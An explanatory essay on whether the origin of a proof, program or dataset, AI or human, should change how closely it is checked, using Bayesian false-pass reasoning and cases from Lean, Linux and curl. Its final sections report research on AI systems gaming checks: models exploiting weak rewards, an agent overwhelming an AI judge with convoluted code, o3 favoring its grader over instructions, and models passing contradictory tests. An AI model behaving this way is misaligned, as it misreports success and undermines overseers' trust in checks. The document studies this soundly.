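# Should where a proof, program or dataset came from change how much checking it gets?

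## What does it mean to let origin decide how much checking a piece of work gets?

Mathematicians, programmers and scientists check one another's work before they build on it, but they have never checked all of it equally closely. Now that AI systems produce proofs, programs and datasets in large numbers, people in these fields disagree about whether the maker of a piece of work should affect how closely others check it. Suppose two journals each receive the same proof, character for character, and a proof-checking program has accepted both copies. One comes from a well-known mathematician who worked on it for two years. The other comes from an AI system that its operator ran thousands of times, keeping the one attempt that passed. Should the two referees read equally closely?

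A proof's origin can change what a referee has reason to expect before reading it and whom the referee can ask when a step is unclear. But two identical proofs are either both valid or both invalid, wherever they came from.

An *artifact* is a finished piece of work that someone can examine apart from its maker, such as a proof, a program or a dataset. Its *provenance* is who or what made it, by what process, and who has handled it since. *Origin-blind checking* gives every artifact of the same kind and the same stakes the same checks, whoever made it. *Origin-sensitive checking* lets provenance change how much checking an artifact gets, or which checks. Origin-blind checking can be strict, as it would be at a journal that required a machine-checked proof from every author.

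### What a pass establishes

How much origin could matter depends on what the check has already settled, and checks differ enormously in this.

A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean or Rocq, in which people write proofs as code and a computer checks every step. The *kernel* is the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say Lean's main kernel is about 8,000 lines of code. Everything else in the system, including any AI model attached to it, only searches for proofs to submit to the kernel. They compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it without having to trust the first.

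When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports, provided that the kernel is sound (in a release note of 28 July 2026, Lean's developers describe fixing a fault that let a malicious program prove anything). Few human readers could guarantee as much, but the guarantee covers only the formal statement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians assume that the numbers start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI system could submit a certified disproof of the theorem in which every step is valid.

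Most software relies on weaker checks. A *test suite* is a collection of inputs paired with the outputs a program should give, and a computer can run the whole collection after every change. A failed test reveals a fault in the program or in the test. If a sorting program passes on fifty lists, its author knows that it sorts those fifty, but it could still fail on others. Engineers at Amazon Web Services built a Lean model of Cedar, a language for deciding who may access what, and according to Freer and Subramanian, the model exposed four bugs that testing had missed.

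People also read the code. On many projects, a contributor opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the program, and a *maintainer*, someone responsible for deciding what enters the project, reviews it and then merges or rejects it. Developers of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) email their changes as patches for the same purpose. Google asks its reviewers to consider design and complexity, and whether the code behaves as its author probably intended. Microsoft, in its *Reviewer Guidance*, asks reviewers to check for unrelated changes. A reviewer can catch a program that correctly implements the wrong behavior, which tests based on the same misunderstanding would miss. But reviewers may differ in what they notice, and may miss problems entirely when tired.

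In mathematics and science the reader is a *referee*, an expert whom a journal editor asks to assess a paper. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, points out that journals want referees to judge separately whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Klowden and Tao describe a looser check for correctness than the line-by-line reading outsiders tend to imagine. Papers in some fields routinely run past a hundred pages, and only the most prominent results are always checked carefully. For the rest, referees rely on what Klowden and Tao call smell, an experienced reader's early sense of whether the argument has a clear strategy and deals with the real difficulty.

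Checking gives less certainty about a dataset than about a proof or a program. A statistical screen looks for patterns that honest measurement would rarely or never produce. If twenty people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a table that gives it as 3.47 contains an error. Such screens can find impossible values and flag unlikely ones, but they cannot show that the survey took place.

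Because so many of these checks depend on human attention, people ration them, and they were doing so by origin long before AI. No mathematician can verify every result that new work depends on, so, according to the Simons Foundation, mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust. Klowden and Tao add that plausible arguments often get through with minimal checking. Together, these habits can let a plausible lemma by a famous mathematician enter the literature when hardly anyone has read it closely. Checking work without regard to origin would therefore end the lighter checking that eminent authors get, as well as the extra suspicion that machine output gets.

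### Four things origin might bear on

People who want origin to count may be making any of four claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The simplest reason to let origin decide how much checking a piece of work gets is that some sources make more errors than others. If one paper in ten from one source is wrong, and one in a thousand from another, a referee with only one free afternoon should use it to check work from the less reliable source. These figures are invented, and real ones would change with every new model. The difference may also stop mattering once a piece of work has passed a strong enough check.

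Two sources could err equally often but make different kinds of errors. According to Klowden and Tao, mathematicians with good intuition mostly make repairable mistakes, and those without it usually produce work that looks flawed on the surface. AI-generated mathematics can look immaculate while asserting, in their example, that all odd numbers are prime. A referee used to human mistakes may therefore look for errors in the wrong places.

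Checking also takes time. Even if AI-written patches were exactly as good as human ones, a maintainer who received five times as many would need more hours to review them. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, writes that the growing number of AI-generated patches in his inbox has begun to cause the strain that people had long predicted. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) see the same danger for journals. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, they argue that referees should not have to tidy up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves.

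Corbet worries more about who answers for the work. He describes a newcomer who sent in a large batch of machine-generated documentation on memory management. Reviewers asked sharp questions and heard nothing back. In the past, Corbet reflects, someone who had produced that many pages by hand would have made at least a minimal attempt to defend them. LWN, a Linux news site, reports a related worry from David Hildenbrand, another kernel developer, that contributors who cannot explain their code will pass his questions on to the tool that wrote it. Answerability affects checking because work usually needs more attention after it is accepted. A reviewer can accept work despite a small doubt if the author will be around to fix what breaks, but has to resolve the doubt first if nobody will be.

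These considerations can support different conclusions about the same artifact. For the two identical proofs, the kernel has removed most of the doubt about the deduction, whoever made it. With both copies, the formal statement may still not mean what the paper claims, and a referee might reasonably trust the mathematician more on that. The copies are equally long, but the mathematician can presumably explain any line, while the AI system's operator may be unable to explain a single one.

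### The main positions

The best argument for judging only the work comes from the design of the kernel, the program that checks proofs. Freer and Subramanian argue that because the kernel is small and independent of the search for proofs, the search can be complex and unreliable without weakening confidence in the proofs the kernel accepts. They treat people, automated procedures and AI agents as legitimate sources of proofs, and write that "the kernel's acceptance is the only standard that matters." On this view, we should be suspicious of everyone's proofs. The link blog skybrian quotes a mathematician who says he stopped trusting many human colleagues on technical details nine years ago. When a counterexample generated by ChatGPT appeared, he first asked whether anyone had formalized it in Lean.

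Acuaviva and Acuaviva, who used ChatGPT to obtain five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, add an argument from incentives. If readers value AI-assisted theorems less, authors have a reason to hide the assistance. They hold that once someone has stated, proved and responsibly verified a theorem, its primary value should not depend on whether it came from pencil and paper, a computer search or an AI system. This argument is about credit and leaves room for extra care in checking. They also want AI-assisted papers to meet a high standard of exposition and verification. Freer and Subramanian leave it to people to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. The case for judging only the work is as strong as the check behind it, so an argument that holds for proofs checked by a kernel does not automatically apply to those checked by a hurried referee.

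Lean's own developers give the case for checking AI work more. In the Lean reference manual they distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which go out of their way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and they class un-reviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For everyday honest work, a pair of blue check marks in the editor is enough. Beyond that the developers set out a ladder of stricter checks:

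- listing every axiom that the proof relies on, which exposes hidden gaps;
- replaying the stored proof through the kernel;
- for high-risk settings such as prize competitions, building the submission in isolation and comparing its statement with a trusted copy.

Freer and Subramanian observe that a language model will find unsound workarounds to get its code to compile even when it has no intention to deceive. But they conclude that the same checks apply regardless.

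For ordinary prose proofs, the argument for considering origin is that readers use shortcuts that may not work on AI-written papers. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes a hundred papers, of which ninety-nine are entirely correct. Unless a reader can tell which one is flawed, all hundred need checking. With human authors, readers pick up clues from the quality of the exposition or the handling of edge cases. If a model can reproduce those clues whether or not the mathematics is correct, readers can't rely on them and have to read each paper in full.

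Others reply that AI work needs a different kind of checking rather than more of it. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that once an argument is formal, the kernel should check the proof and people should read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, a short part that no kernel can judge. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) similarly asks for standards that address the particular risks of automated techniques. Miranda's advice applies equally to a formalization that a person wrote by hand, so it justifies treating AI work differently only if AI systems get statements wrong more often than people do, or in less visible ways.

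Others would base the amount of checking on how the work was produced, regardless of who produced it. Al Viro, a kernel developer whom LWN quotes, calls AI tools "a force multiplier" for the many people who had already spent years submitting machine-generated patches they did not understand. On this view, the label "AI" is the wrong criterion. Dan Carpenter (2026), on the kernel's mailing list, proposed telling contributors to expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of a contribution a tool generated. Someone who ran an old-fashioned script across ten thousand files would then face a harder review than someone who wrote most of a short patch and used AI for a line or two. The mathematician with the two-year proof would lose any advantage if it turned out that this proof, too, was the only survivor of thousands of automated attempts.

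Timothy Chow makes a compatible point in a Lean forum discussion that began with Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025). A state promoting a rigged cryptographic design, an AI model that is good at smooth talk and at finding subtle bugs, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake are all adversaries of a sort. Chow thinks checkers should say which of these they mean to guard against and choose their checks accordingly.

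A rule based on process needs a lot of information that often only the author has, such as how many attempts there were and how much of the result a person read. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* invite contributors to supply such details and let each maintainer decide whether to treat the contribution like any other, reject it outright, or ask for extra testing and review it with extra scrutiny. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wanted its documentation to treat AI as "just a tool", and Willison (2026) quotes him expressing the same view in July. Much of his argument was practical. Torvalds (2026) wrote on the mailing list in January that people who send in careless AI output won't label it as such, so the documentation can only ever be for good actors.

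## When is origin evidence about correctness, once a check has been passed?

Logic textbooks teach that judging a claim by where it came from is a mistake, called the *genetic fallacy*. A theorem does not become false because a fraud or a machine proved it. By that standard, a referee who reads an AI system's proof more closely than a mathematician's identical proof is committing the fallacy.

Philosophers usually explain the genetic fallacy with a distinction that goes back at least to Hans Reichenbach in 1938, between how someone arrived at a belief (the context of discovery) and what supports it (the context of justification). A mathematician who gets the idea for a theorem in a dream still has to prove it before a journal will publish it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) describes the fallacy as traditionally resulting from confusing the two contexts.

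Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that some arguments from a belief's origin to its truth are good. If someone with sharp eyesight looks at a mat from a few feet away in daylight and forms a belief about whether a cat is on it, that belief is probably true, because beliefs formed that way nearly always are. Klement accepts that who holds the belief does not affect whether the cat is there.

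Arguments that a claim is false because it came from a bad source are weaker. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it but doesn't give a reason to think it false. Klement says that would require a source that is wrong more often than right, and he thinks such sources are rare.

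"An AI system wrote this, therefore it is wrong" is a bad argument, but a referee can decide how long to spend on a paper without concluding that it is wrong. A 5% chance of a serious error can justify another day's reading. The reference entry *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) is consistent with this, since it limits the fallacy to conclusions drawn solely from origin and allows that a claim's history can be informative.

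The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a claim's origin stops being informative only when the claim has rock-solid independent justification. He imagines someone who came to believe, while drunk, that there is no largest prime number. The drinking is irrelevant once the proof is at hand. But if a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will reasonably take the claim less seriously. Most checks on proofs and programs give a justification weaker than the prime number proof but stronger than the friend's word.

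### What readers take on trust

Readers also take much of any long paper or program on the author's word, and philosophers disagree about what entitles them to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. Origin can matter on both views, because it can give a reductionist a reason to trust or a non-reductionist a reason to doubt. The views differ on what to do when a reader knows nothing about the source, as is often the case when a maintainer receives a patch from a new account.

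The blogger TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that a text doesn't convey everything relevant about the thought behind it ("text does not screen off thought"), so origin would matter even if two texts were identical. Readers want an author to stake some reputation on a claim, so they can track who tends to be right, and to be available for follow-up questions.

TsviBT also concedes that thinking harder about a text without changing it doesn't make it any truer. The argument is therefore strongest for claims that readers can't easily verify, and TsviBT thinks most of what people tell one another is like this. It is less relevant to whether a proof is valid when readers can check the proof with a kernel themselves.

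### The risk that remains after a pass

We can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much origin still matters after a check. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the theorem to explain why medical advice deserves more weight from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. The weight depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim were true divided by its probability if the claim were false. In two experiments, they found that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source had a multiplicative effect on how strong people found the argument, as the theorem predicts.

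The same reasoning works when the evidence is a passed check. Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that a piece of work from some source is correct. Assume that the check accepts all correct work and accepts a wrong piece of work with probability *f*, its *false-pass rate*.

Of everything the source submits, a share *p* is correct, and all of that passes. A share 1 − *p* is wrong, and a fraction *f* of that passes too, which comes to (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that work is wrong, given that it passed, is the wrong passes divided by all the passes:

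P(wrong | pass) = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *p*)

Suppose one source is right 95% of the time and another 60% of the time, and both face a check that passes all correct work and a tenth of wrong work. Out of 1,000 submissions from the first source, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong, and 5 of the wrong ones pass. So 5 of the 955 that pass are wrong, or about 0.5%. Out of 1,000 from the second source, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong, and 40 of the wrong ones pass. So 40 of the 640 that pass are wrong, or about 6.3%.

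The table compares this check with a stronger one that accepts wrong work only one time in a million. It also shows a third case, in which the stronger check accepts wrong work more often, but only from the second source.

| Source | Correct before the check (*p*) | False-pass rate (*f*) | Wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 10% | about 0.5% |
| Second | 60% | 10% | about 6.3% |
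| First | 95% | one in a million | about 1 in 19 million |
| Second | 60% | one in a million | about 1 in 1.5 million |
| Second | 60% | 1% | about 0.7% |

With the strong check, no sensible referee would care which source a proof came from. The check nearly *screens off* origin, meaning that once someone knows the result, origin gives almost no further evidence about correctness. Similarly, the month is a fair guide to whether the ice on a pond will hold, but it adds almost nothing once someone has drilled through the ice and measured twenty centimetres.

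"Nearly" is needed because the check doesn't remove the relative difference between the sources. Passing the check multiplies the odds of error by *f*. If *f* is the same for both sources, the second source's odds of error stay about 13 times the first's, however strict the check is. A strict check makes both risks so small that a thirteenfold difference between them isn't worth acting on. Only a check that never accepts wrong work would screen off origin completely.

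In the last row of the table, the second source is as reliable as before, but the check catches only 99% of its errors, so the risk after a pass is about ten thousand times higher. A drop in the source's reliability would have raised the risk much less. Even if the source were right only once in a hundred attempts, the risk after a pass would be about 0.01%, provided *f* stayed at one in a million. After a strong check, then, origin matters mainly when it changes *f*.

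Origin could change *f* in several ways. An AI system's operator may have tried thousands of candidates against the check and kept one that passed. The source may also have helped create the check. *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026), a programmer's essay, objects to developers letting language models write their tests, arguing that this turns testing into a ritual when it should be an application of the scientific method. A model that writes both a program and its tests may build the same misreading into both, so identical code would face a stiffer check if someone else had written the tests.

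*f* can also vary between human authors. Klement describes a mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem and takes comfort from their own good record of spotting bad proofs. That comfort fades if someone points out that they accepted this proof under great stress or under pressure to publish. The proof is the same, but the author's own reading of it was a weaker check than usual.

The formula makes checks look better than they are because it assumes that they never reject correct work and that they actually took place. If a hurried referee rejected half of all correct papers while still passing a tenth of the wrong ones, the risk after a pass would roughly double for both sources. Readers can confirm that a proof was checked by running the proof checker themselves. If they only read "formally verified" in an abstract, they are relying on the author's word, so the author's reliability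 matters again.

### When a second check is worth its cost

Knowing the remaining risk doesn't settle whether to do anything about it. That also depends on how much harm an error would cause, how many of the remaining errors another check would find, and what the check would cost. A further check is worth doing when

P(wrong | pass) × share of errors it catches × loss from an error > cost of the check

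Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an error in a published lemma would waste 1,000 hours of other people's work, and that a second referee would take 10 hours and catch 80% of the errors that got past the first. If the lemma is wrong, the second reading saves 800 hours on average, so it saves more time than it takes when the chance of error is above 10/800, or 1.25%. Work from the less reliable source that has passed the weak check has a 6.3% chance of error, so a second reading would save about 50 hours on average. For the more reliable source, at 0.5%, it would save only about 4.

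With these figures, the referee should treat the two sources differently, but only because an error would waste between 200 and about 2,400 hours. Neither paper would need a second reading if the loss were smaller, and both would if it were larger. A journal that asks for a second reading of every result on which much later work will depend therefore has little need to consider who wrote it.

Philosophers of science call the general point "inductive risk". Heather Douglas gives the example, repeated in *Inductive Risk*, of toxicologists who must decide how strong the statistical evidence has to be before they conclude that dioxin increased the rate of cancer. They could be wrong either way, so how much evidence they should require depends partly on the harm each mistake would do.

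The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, do something like this. People who find a security flaw in a program normally report it privately so that the maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. In October, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would handle only flaws of high or critical severity in private and the rest in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers were nearly overwhelmed by reports, and that over the last few years they could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity. They sort reports by the harm a flaw could do, regardless of whether a person or a program found it.

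The rule also shows what each of the four reasons for considering origin affects. How often a source errs determines *p*. The kind of errors it makes affects *f* and the share of remaining errors that a second check would catch. That share can be small if the second check resembles the first, since two referees with the same habits tend to miss the same things. If a second reading caught only 10% of the remaining errors, the threshold for doing one would rise to 10%, and even the less reliable source's paper would not justify it, though a different kind of check might still be justified. An author who will stay and repair mistakes reduces the loss.

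Oddly, the rule taken literally means less checking for work that is harder to check. If a paper is so long-winded that the second reading takes 30 hours, the line rises from 1.25% to 3.75%. A referee who doesn't want to reward bad writing this way can send the paper back and ask for a clearer version, an option the formula leaves out.

### Objections to using group error rates

This assumes that someone knows *p*, but people usually guess it from the group a source belongs to, such as "AI-assisted" or "first-time contributor." Careful people in a group with a bad record can fairly complain about that. Suppose the second source is really a group of contributors, half of whom are right 95% of the time and half 25% of the time, for an average of 60%. Work that passes the weak check has a 0.5% chance of being wrong if it came from a careful member, and about a 23% chance if it came from a careless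 one. A maintainer who uses the group's 6.3% for everyone will spend too much time checking the careful members' work and trust the careless members' work too much.

The unfairness is milder than it would be in hiring, because the careful contributor gets a second reading and can still get the patch in. But the delay still counts against the rule. Treating everyone alike can also delay careful contributors. After a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, some from people who seemed not to understand their own changes, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, notes that the limit applies whether or not contributors use AI. A programmer who writes every line by hand now faces the same limit because of what other people did with AI tools.

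The group's figure may also be wrong, and a referee who claims to rely on it may never have seen any data. Economists usually attribute discrimination either to dislike of a group or to accurate statistics about it. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) point to inaccurate beliefs as a further source, which fewer than 7% of the empirical papers they surveyed had considered.

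Even an accurate figure can go out of date. Stenberg complained throughout 2025 about AI-generated security reports that described nonexistent flaws. In slides from early 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70% of submissions were junk, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. On 1 February the project stopped paying rewards for reports. But Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covered a talk from that winter in which Stenberg also said that AI tools sometimes found flaws other tools had missed.

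By 22 April, Stenberg was using the heading "No more AI slop" (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). In May, Willison quoted him as saying that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and that their quality was "way higher than ever before" (*The pressure*, 2026). When people urged him in October to ignore the AI-made reports, Stenberg replied that they were "typically accurate and correct," though much too wordy, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave curl's users exposed (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

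According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April post, nearly every report by spring showed signs of AI assistance, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16%. A maintainer who had decided in January to assume that AI-assisted reports were junk would have been badly wrong by then, and the label would no longer have helped distinguish real vulnerabilities from junk.

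Munton (2019) points out in *Beyond accuracy* that a statistic about a group can be accurate without being *projectable*, that is, without being a good guide to unexamined cases. An error rate may describe one year's AI models perfectly and be useless for the next year's. A change need not be large to reverse a decision. If the second source in the invented example improved from 60% to 90% correct, the risk after the weak check would fall from 6.3% to 1.1%, just under the line for a second reading.

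An outdated opinion of a source does more harm when the source has got worse than when it has improved. A referee who gives that improved source a reading it no longer needs spends 10 hours to save about 9. A referee who skips the reading because a source used to be good, when it is now right only 60% of the time, saves 10 hours and loses 50. This favors caution if the referee has the time, which Stenberg's team often doesn't. In the 6 October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) put the work at hours to days per issue and noted that better reports take longer.

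A good track record makes much of this unnecessary. An unknown member of the mixed crowd is equally likely to be careful or careless. If three of their contributions turn out to be correct, the chance that they are careful rises from 50% to about 98%, and the group average is no longer needed. People seem to reason in roughly this way without being taught to. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people judge a message partly by its source and then revise their opinion of the source based on the message.

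But a record is only useful for the kind of claim it covers. In November, curl received 45 reports of security vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. The maintainers had signed up for the service (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). After several days' work, Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five of the reports as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

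So the scanner was right 91% of the time when it reported a fault in the code, and 11% of the time when it classified the fault as a security hole. A maintainer could reasonably accept its fault reports without checking them, but check every claim that a fault is a security hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same pattern among friends, who are reliable about their own taste in music and less so about politics.

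Newcomers have no record, so their group's track record may be the only one available. An AI tool's record may also stop applying when its developer replaces the underlying model. Klement mentions the problem of how broadly to define the process that produced a belief, which philosophers have never settled. The relevant record could be that of AI systems in general, of this model, or of this model when used by this person. A narrower category fits the case better but leaves fewer past cases to count.

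A record made up only of passes can also mislead. If a test suite misses a certain kind of error, a contributor who makes that error every time will have a spotless record. To find out how often bad patches from a source get through, a maintainer has to recheck some of the patches that passed, using a different method.

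## Why does searching against a checker weaken what a pass shows?

If you correct every word a spell-checker flags in a letter, a few mistakes will probably remain, most of them real words in the wrong place, such as "form" for "from". The spell-checker may catch 95% of typing errors in general, but running it again won't catch any of these, because they are the ones it missed the first time.

Tests are more likely to let at least one wrong patch through when they are run on many. An error is accidental if someone wrote a single patch and, without regard to the tests, happened to make a mistake they miss. If an operator instead had an AI system write a thousand patches and submitted a wrong one that passed, the error is selected. Tests that miss one wrong patch in a hundred will usually catch the mistake in a single patch, but a thousand wrong patches will almost certainly include one that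 passes.

*Search pressure* is how many attempts and how much optimization went into passing the check. AI systems make it easy to apply a lot of search pressure.

### A model of repeated attempts

Suppose a mathematical claim has a 50% chance of being true (the figures here are invented). An AI system makes *n* attempts to prove it, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. If the claim is true, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a valid proof, which the checker accepts. If the claim is false, no valid proof exists, but each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an invalid proof that the checker accepts. The operator reports only that one of the *n* attempts passed.

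The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95ⁿ if the claim is true and 1 − 0.9999ⁿ if it is false. Since the two cases were equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

P(true | a pass within *n* attempts) = (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / ((1 − 0.95ⁿ) + (1 − 0.9999ⁿ))

| Attempts | Chance of a pass if true | Chance of a pass if false | Probability that the claim is true, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.998 |
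| 100 | 99.4% | 1% | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.61 |

By the hundredth attempt, the search has almost certainly found a proof if the claim is true, so further attempts do little except give a false claim more chances to pass. With unlimited attempts, a pass would be certain whether the claim was true or false, so the reader's probability that it is true would be back at 0.5.

The risk of a false pass is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the false-pass rate of each. If a bad proof passed only once in a billion attempts, 10,000 attempts would carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is too small for the number of attempts to matter. This is why a proof kernel withstands blind search far better than a test suite does, although every attempt would have a chance of hitting any fault in the kernel.

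A pass is weaker evidence when it follows many failures, because a true claim would usually have passed sooner. The number of attempts an operator is willing to make doesn't weaken the evidence by itself. In this model, if the first attempt passes, the claim has a 0.998 probability of being true, even if the operator was willing to make 10,000 attempts. A first pass on attempt 122 leaves the claim with about even odds of being true, and a first pass on attempt 200 leaves it with only a 2% chance.

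The operator could also run all 10,000 attempts and count the passes. A true claim would produce about 500 and a false one about 1, so the count would show whether the claim is true. Reporting only that "it passed" is weak evidence mainly because it omits the count.

In real searches, though, attempts resemble one another, and far fewer than 5% of them may prove a hard theorem. If a true claim also had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing per attempt, even a pass on the first try would leave the reader with even odds that the claim is true.

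### When extra attempts do no harm

This argument applies only when repeated attempts target the same claim. Suppose instead that the system makes 10,000 attempts, each on a different claim, and half the claims are true. It will find about 250 valid proofs and an average of 0.5 false passes, so about one pass in 500 will be false, the same share as for a single attempt. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches the same result for AI-generated solutions to mathematical problems. It finds that the share of passes that are false depends on the solver's ability and the checker's defects, not on the number of samples.

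The number of false passes still grows, so a journal that published ten times as many of these proofs would publish ten times as many wrong ones. A reader of any one proof has no extra reason to doubt it, unless the operator has picked out the most surprising results to publicize, which were less likely to be true before they were checked.

Even many attempts at the same task can be harmless if the task has a solution. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for picking at random among the attempts that pass. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt passes, and *a* the chance that it passes and is also correct. The chance of ending up with a correct answer after *N* attempts is

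(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of passes that are correct, which does not depend on *N*. The second is the chance that anything passes at all, which grows with *N*. So if the odds on a task are fixed and known, a pass on the thousandth attempt is as likely to be correct as a pass on the first.

But usually nobody knows the odds, and failed attempts suggest that they are bad. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming exercises. They took the first solution that passed the ordinary tests and then ran a much larger set of tests on it. The share of passes that were false grew as they allowed more attempts. This happened even though each attempt was independent of the last, because the models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts,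 and more of the passes on the remaining hard ones were false. A false claim in the invented model is the extreme case of a hard exercise.

When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. For some models and some assumed levels of harm, it was zero. These models are old and weak by current standards, and many problems that were hard for them are now easy. But a stronger model still has problems that it almost never solves, and people are most likely to run thousands of attempts on those.

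### Training against the check

So far, each attempt has been made without knowing how earlier ones did. A search that gets feedback can pass the checker more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers that make mistakes. In one study, an attacking program tried to get patches already known to be wrong past the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise and try again. These figures measure how often a deliberate attack can beat the tests, and ordinary mistakes would get through less often.

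Training can have a longer-lasting effect. In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward some of a model's outputs and adjust the model to make similar ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward often depends on passing an automatic check. If wrong work sometimes passes, the model may learn to produce more of that kind of wrong work, which raises the false-pass rate itself. The higher rate would then affect even a later user who makes only one attempt.

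Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions at random. The model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards, because random errors give it nothing consistent to learn. In another, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a similar drop.

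Those researchers planted the weakness, but a model can also find one without help. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) that learned during training to fill its outputs with strings of increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model judging the agent's work, which then passed wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a style check.

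Training against a weak checker doesn't always make false passes more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming exercises with about three tests each, and trained identical copies using about a hundred different tests per exercise. In the first of three model families, almost half of the false passes that earned a reward were genuinely wrong code. Yet false passes were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the models trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the copies. The weak tests missed errors that the models were already making before training, and training did not add to them. Zhang ran only 400 training steps in the main experiment and says that larger models might behave differently.

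The quality of the checker seems to matter too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained against a weak AI grader got rapidly rising scores from it, but their scores from a panel of stronger graders rose much less. With a stronger training grader, the two sets of scores rose together, and the share of new credit that was wrongly awarded stayed roughly level, though on medical questions it was still between 15% and 21%.

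For large commercial models, the evidence is less controlled. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available, such as skipping a verification step. The models exploited the shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%, and Thaman associates higher rates with reinforcement learning. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which the instructions for OpenAI's o3 model conflicted with its grader. The model favored the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on.

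### How often models pass tests without doing the task

A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring. To measure this, researchers need tasks on which they can tell a real success from a false one.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so any program that passed must have broken them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of short contest problems. On another version of the software tasks, letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut it almost to zero. These rates apply when no honest solution can pass, which is a harsher condition than most programming involves.

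In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that do have honest solutions: building 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, but the researchers withheld tests that combined several features. Nearly every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the software.

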